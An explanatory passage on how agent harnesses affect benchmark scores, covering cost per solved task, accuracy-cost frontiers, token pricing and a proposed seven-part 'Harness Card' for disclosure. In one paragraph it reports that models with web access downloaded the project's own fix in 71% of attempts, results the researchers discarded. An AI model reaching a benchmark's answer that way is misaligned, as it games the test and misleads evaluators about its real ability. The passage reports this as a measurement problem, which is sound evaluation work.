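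A benchmark's instructions can also conflict with the harness's. AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues found that one harness required them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

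### Reporting cost beside success

The usual measure is cost per solved task: the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Including failures matters because they tend to be long. In Dan and colleagues' tests, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much output as the median successful one.

Cost per solved task can still understate what an improvement costs. Over two runs of GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per success, and OpenCode passed 36 at 1.36 yuan. The five extra successes added about 127 yuan, or 25 yuan each. That could be worthwhile if each solved task saves an engineer an hour, but Liu and Han's data can't rule out luck as the reason for the extra successes.

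Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the *frontier*, the agents that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. On Online-Mind2Web, SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, and their scores were two points apart. The two agents differ in both model and harness, so the comparison doesn't show how much the harness adds to the cost.

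Prices change faster than scores. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, which would move it on any chart of dollar costs. Readers can apply current prices only if the report also gives separate token counts for new input, repeated input and output. GLM-5.3-Flash's provider charges 29% of the normal price for repeated input, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's charges 3%, so two harnesses that use the same total tokens can cost very different amounts.

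### What developers need to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that would accompany every submitted score. It has seven parts:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Execution | Type of container, file and network access, limits on time and steps |
| Tools | The tools and their descriptions, and how the harness reports errors |
| Context | Maximum length, how the harness shortens or retrieves old text, any lasting memory |
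| Scheduling | When the agent retries, stops, undoes its work or delegates it |
| Observability | Which logs exist, and whether others can audit failures |
| Verification | Checks the agent or harness makes on its own work |
| Governance | What the agent may do, and when it needs a person's approval |

Network access alone can change a score considerably. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's own fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those results.

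A card also needs an exact version number, because harnesses change quickly. Liu and Han report that popular ones release more than two updates a day. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 releases of one harness with the same model. Liu and Han say that success rates didn't improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

The model's settings matter as much as the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on ShellBench rose from 50.5% at its lowest effort setting to 66.4% at its highest, a larger change than most harness swaps produced. The model ranked fourth when Koc and colleagues averaged its results across the three effort settings, but first at the highest setting. The card should also name the provider used to access the model, because Kapoor and colleagues found that resellers may serve versions with different numerical precision.

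Disclosing the details of a harness doesn't correct the score, because a reader who learns that one agent had 50 steps and another had 300 still can't tell how many points the extra steps added. Companies may also refuse to describe a commercial harness in detail, since it is part of what they sell. And a card can only list what the developers know about. Kapoor and colleagues had to throw out results they had already paid for on an airline customer-service benchmark after they reviewed the logs and found that the harness's built-in examples included tasks from the test.

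Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun of the same agent next to every claimed difference between harnesses. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination, and it doesn't require a company to reveal how its harness works. A rerun would show whether a 2-point gain from a new harness is larger than the change from running the old one again, but not whether the gain carries over to another model.
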